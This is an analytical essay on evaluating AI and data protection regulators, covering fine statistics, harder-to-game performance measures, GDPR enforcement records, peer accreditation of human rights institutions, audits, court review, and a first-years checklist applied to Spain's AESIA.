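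The department had a law to enforce and had done 32 reviews, but these did not by themselves show that it was doing its job. Anyone judging an AI authority needs three kinds of evidence. The statute, budget and staff list show that the authority exists. Its cases, tests, orders and decision times show that it acts. Evidence that companies and public bodies behave differently as a result is the hardest to establish, but changing their behaviour is the reason for having an authority.

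An authority can do well on measures of activity and effect without establishing whether the conduct it investigated was lawful. In Sweden, IMY closed its case on the welfare agency's risk scoring within five months, after the agency had dropped the risk profile, but never determined whether the scoring had been lawful.

### Why counts of fines mislead

People often rank regulators by their fines because fines are easy to count. In 2022 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, received 15,128 complaints and imposed 378 fines, or one for every 40 complaints. These figures come from *Data Protection Day* (2025) by noyb, a privacy group that files many complaints itself. In 2025 the AEPD received 30,931 complaints and 325 cases ended in a fine, or one for every 95 complaints, according to the consultancy BDO (2026). The ratio fell by more than half mainly because complaints had doubled,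 so the fall is weak evidence that the authority had become more lenient. BDO also reports that handling times rose by about half, which is more worrying.

The total value of fines is no better a measure. ISMS Forum's *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026) counted 526 data protection fines in Europe in 2025, worth €1.17 billion, almost half of it from a single fine of €530 million. Some fines are also reduced or annulled on appeal, like the Italian fine against OpenAI. The law firm activeMind.legal reports that in two countries with several hundred court cases each, judges reduced or annulled about a third of the fines.

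The pattern of fines may also reflect who complains about whom. An audit of New York City's buildings department (New York City Comptroller, 2025) found that anonymous complaints prompted almost all of the department's enforcement. Seven of the ten districts with the highest total fines were in low-income communities. Buildings elsewhere may have been in equally poor condition, because the department seldom looked without a complaint.

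A count of fines also leaves out prevention. In September 2026 the Spanish data protection authority warned a company that was considering an AI tool for screening CVs (AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026)). Two weeks later it warned two town councils about planned video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). These warnings may have done more good than a fine years later if the company and the councils changed their plans, which someone has to check.

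### Measures that are harder to game

The best measure of an authority's effect is probably the rate of serious breaches in a random sample. Each year, the authority could draw 40 public-sector AI systems at random, inspect them all by the same method and publish the result. If 20 of them had serious breaches in the first year and 10 in the third, the rate would have fallen from 50 to 25 percent. With samples this small, the true fall could be from about 5 to 45 percentage points. The authority could reasonably claim an improvement but not its precise size, and some of the improvement might have other causes, such as a lawsuit or better software.

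An authority should pick agencies or employers at random and ask each which AI systems it uses, rather than sample only from declared systems. In New York, the department had trouble finding breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish their bias audits, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Most other measures need a second figure beside them, because an authority can improve one number without doing better work.

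| Measure | How to make it look better | Figure to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a decision | Close easy cases and leave the hard ones | Age of the ten oldest open cases |
| Share of orders obeyed | Order only what the company has already agreed to do | Results of a new test six months later |
| Share of decisions that courts uphold | Avoid difficult opponents | Number of decisions against ministries and large companies |
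| Number of systems tested | Choose simple systems | Number of people each system affects |

Targets that an authority sets for itself are the easiest to meet. AEPD's *Informe de cumplimiento del Plan de actuación 2025* assesses 72 objectives and 167 actions, and counts an action as completed if the authority reached at least 95 percent of its own target. That helps managers, but parliament cannot learn from it whether the targets were worth reaching. The *Memoria de actividades 2025*, the annual report of Spain's transparency council (Consejo de Transparencia), is more useful because it has a section on whether public bodies complied with the council's decisions.

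### The record of data protection authorities

Data protection authorities are the closest precedent, having worked under the GDPR for more than eight years. The national authorities answered a questionnaire about their own work for EDPB (2023), the European Data Protection Board's contribution to a review of that law. The table combines some of their answers with noyb's calculation of how many cases ended in a fine.

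| Country | Staff, 2022 | Decisions using corrective powers, 2022 | Average months to close a complaint | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 218 | 774 | 2 | – |
| France | 270 | 178 | 6 | 0.10% |
| Sweden | 105 | 67 | 2.4 | 0.25% |
| Ireland | 196 | – | 5.5 | 0.26% |
| Netherlands | 173.5 | 17 | – | 0.03% |

Across all countries, noyb found that 1.3 percent of cases ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest share, 6.84 percent, and the Netherlands the lowest. To get these numbers, noyb divided the number of fines by the total number of complaints and investigations opened on the authorities' own initiative. This makes the authorities look somewhat worse than they are, because some complaints are unfounded and a single fine can settle hundreds of complaints.

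The calculation should also count orders and reprimands. Spain in 2022 had about one decision using corrective powers for every 20 complaints, twice the rate for fines alone. This figure is rough because some decisions concerned complaints from earlier years or cases with no complaint. Corrective measures can also be mild. In *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that 64 percent of 159 measures in EU-level cases were reprimands.

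Spain's authority took about 45 times as many corrective decisions as the Dutch one, with only a quarter more staff. Some of this gap must reflect different choices about which cases to pursue, but national laws and ways of counting also differ. Denmark's authority cannot impose fines itself, the Czech one cannot fine public bodies, and Slovenia lacked the necessary law until 2023. It is therefore safer to compare an authority with its own past record than with authorities in other countries.

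Average times ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania, but the hardest cases can take much longer. Ireland reported an average of five and a half months, but its decisions on Facebook and Instagram advertising took more than four and a half years. Many complaints also end without a ruling. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*, the Irish council objected that 83 percent of cross-border complaints to Ireland's authority ended in an "amicable resolution". A settlement like this may give the complainant a quick result, but it doesn't help other people with the same problem.

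The authorities replied through the EDPB that they use their powers "whenever appropriate", that cases are becoming more complex and that most authorities lack the resources for their growing number of tasks. Noyb doubts that money is the main problem, because the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 percent between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines. That is a fair challenge, though the extra money may have gone to new duties. Noyb also complains that the authority costs far more than it collects in fines, but this argument is much weaker because a regulator does not have to make a profit.

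There is little direct evidence on whether fines change behaviour. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 percent said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said fines against others had an influence. The respondents were giving opinions about colleagues rather than reporting what companies did, but their answers suggest that an authority gains something by publishing its decisions.

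### Reports under Article 24

A party must submit its first report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, so no state will have to submit one before 2029. This report and the periodic ones that follow must describe what the party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks in the private sector. The Council of Europe's commentary leaves the format to the Conference, so a government could describe its new authority without saying how many cases it has decided.

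The Conference should ask every party for the same figures, including the number of systems tested, the number of orders issued and obeyed, and the median time to a decision. It should also invite comments from human rights bodies and civil society, because governments will be describing their own work. The drafters encourage parties to invite signatories to share information too, so Norway or the United Kingdom could try a reporting format before ratifying.

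### Grading by peers

National human rights institutions grade each other against the Paris Principles, which the UN adopted in 1993 and which require independence from government, a broad mandate and adequate resources. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) gives an A for full compliance and a B for partial compliance. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with an A in November 2024. Only A-rated institutions can vote in the alliance, hold leadership roles and take part directly in the UN Human Rights Council (ThePrint, 2025).

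The procedure runs as follows:

1. The institution sends its founding law, budget and annual reports to a committee of four A-status institutions, one from each world region.
2. The committee also reads submissions from civil society, questions the institution and recommends a grade or defers its decision.
3. The institution has 28 days to challenge a change of grade, as ThePrint explains.
4. Before an institution loses its A, it normally gets a year to prove that it deserves to keep it.
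5. The committee repeats the review every five years, or earlier if there are complaints (The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal human rights body set to retain its 'A' global ranking*, 2025).

India's case shows how slow this can be. The committee formally raised concerns about India's human rights commission in 2011 (Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status*, 2026). It deferred its decision in 2016, 2023 and 2024, then recommended downgrading the commission to B status in March 2025. The reasons included police officers working as investigators and a secretary general chosen by the government (The Wire's *India's National Human Rights Commission Faces Historic Downgrade*). India challenged the recommendation with the support of institutions from Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe (Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau Must Uphold SCA's Downgrade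 Recommendation for the NHRCI*, 2025). India lost in December 2025, but GANHRI moved the final review from March to November 2026. On 4 December, *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) still described the downgrade as a recommendation.

Hungary's human rights commissioner lost its A grade in 2022, after the committee found that it had not spoken out enough on the rights of groups such as ethnic minorities, refugees and LGBTI people. The grade can therefore reflect what an institution does as well as its legal status. But human rights groups argued in MENA Rights Group's *Civil society flags procedural and substantive flaws* (2026) that Egypt's council had kept an A that its performance did not justify.

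AI authorities could copy parts of this. They would first need a more precise standard than Article 26, and the data protection rules on independence would be a good start. They would also need a way to grade a country in which 15 bodies share the work. A single letter grade would suit such a country badly, and new authorities that depend on each other for help may hesitate to give a B. A better system would have two foreign authorities and a human rights body review each country every three years, or sooner after serious complaints. The reviewers should publish their recommendations, as GANHRI does in a public database. A bad review should have consequences, such as the loss of a seat in a working group.

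### Auditors, parliaments and courts

A state audit office, unlike most outsiders, can examine the authority's files and repeat its work. The New York auditors did this for two years of enforcement and made test calls to find out what happens to a complaint (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In another audit, in August 2026, state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest report listed a record number of tools, according to City & State (2026). That is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

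Audits have more effect when auditors follow up. The New York City Comptroller once criticised a commission that checks whether city agencies treat their employees equally. A later audit found that the commission had carried out all three of the Comptroller's recommendations, including two it had disagreed with, and had audited the 27 agencies it had previously skipped.

Parliaments can ask for figures that an authority might not otherwise publish. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee did so in 2021, and the EDPB supplied statistics on staff, corrective powers, appeals and decision times. A national committee should ask for the same figures every year, because an authority that chooses its own figures can drop the ones that are getting worse.

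People who have complained to an authority can also challenge its decision in court. In Case C-26/22, two people objected that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, kept records of their discharge from debt for three years, while the public register deleted them after six months. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse found no breach. It argued that judges could check only whether it had handled the complaint properly, much as they would for a petition. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that judges must be able to review the substance of such a decision in full.

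In the savings bank case, C-768/21, the Court limited what a complainant can demand, but it allowed an authority to take no corrective measure only in exceptional cases and only if the law remains properly enforced. Together, the judgments mean that an authority must investigate and defend its conclusion in court, but does not have to punish every breach.

A right to sue is less useful if the courts are slow. Austria's data protection authority has six months to decide a complaint, but noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* says that three years is not unusual, even for an unlawful cookie banner, and that appeals take several more years. For complaints under the AI Act, national law has to provide the right to sue.

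### A checklist for the first three years

| Year | What to check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coverage | A list of AI uses with the responsible body for each | An exception for a powerful ministry |
| 1 | Leadership | Appointment procedure and grounds for dismissal | The minister can replace the head at will |
| 1 | Staff | Filled posts by type of expertise | Technical posts still vacant after a year |
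| 1 | Complaints | Number received and results of test complaints | Almost no complaints, or no published number |
| 1 | Starting point | Breach rate in a first random sample | No sample, so no later comparison |
| 2 | Own investigations | Cases opened without a complaint | The authority only reacts |
| 2 | Tests | Systems tested, with methods | Officials read documents but never run a system |
| 2 | Speed | Median time and the oldest open cases | The median falls while old cases get older |
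| 2 | Public bodies | Investigations of ministries and agencies | Every case concerns a private company |
| 3 | Orders | Results of new inspections | The only proof is a letter from the company |
| 3 | Effect | Breach rate in a new random sample | The authority reports only its own activity |
| 3 | Outside review | Audit report, court results and the authority's replies | The authority or its ministry evaluates itself |

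Spain's AESIA has published enough to partly test whether it is working. It has around 30 staff, somewhat below the 40 or so planned at the start, according to a review of its first year (AESIA, 2025). The agency is established, with a statute, a director general and an office. Its leadership is more concerning because six of the eight members of its governing council represent ministries; the others are an AI expert and the director general (ESMARTCITY, 2025).

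Some AI systems may also end up outside an authority's supervision. The AI bill that the Spanish government sent to parliament would also change the tax code. According to AEDAF, an association of tax advisers, this change would shield the tax administration's AI systems from outside supervisors, including AESIA. Tax advisers have an interest in seeing how those systems choose whom to audit, but their objection is serious, and Germany's law has a similar weakness.

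The review mentions more than a hundred events and over 12,000 "impacts", a term it does not define. It also says that AESIA was monitoring possible banned systems, without saying how many, and that people could send questions to a new citizens' mailbox. It gives no figures for complaints, investigations or tests. AESIA could not impose fines until August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), so the lack of fines is not a failing. But it could have published how many questions it received and how many suspected banned systems it examined.

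The review contains no evidence that AESIA has had an effect, though a year was too short to expect much. AESIA could set a baseline by inspecting a random sample of systems in public agencies before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. It could already report what it concluded about each system suspected of being banned and whether anyone still uses it.
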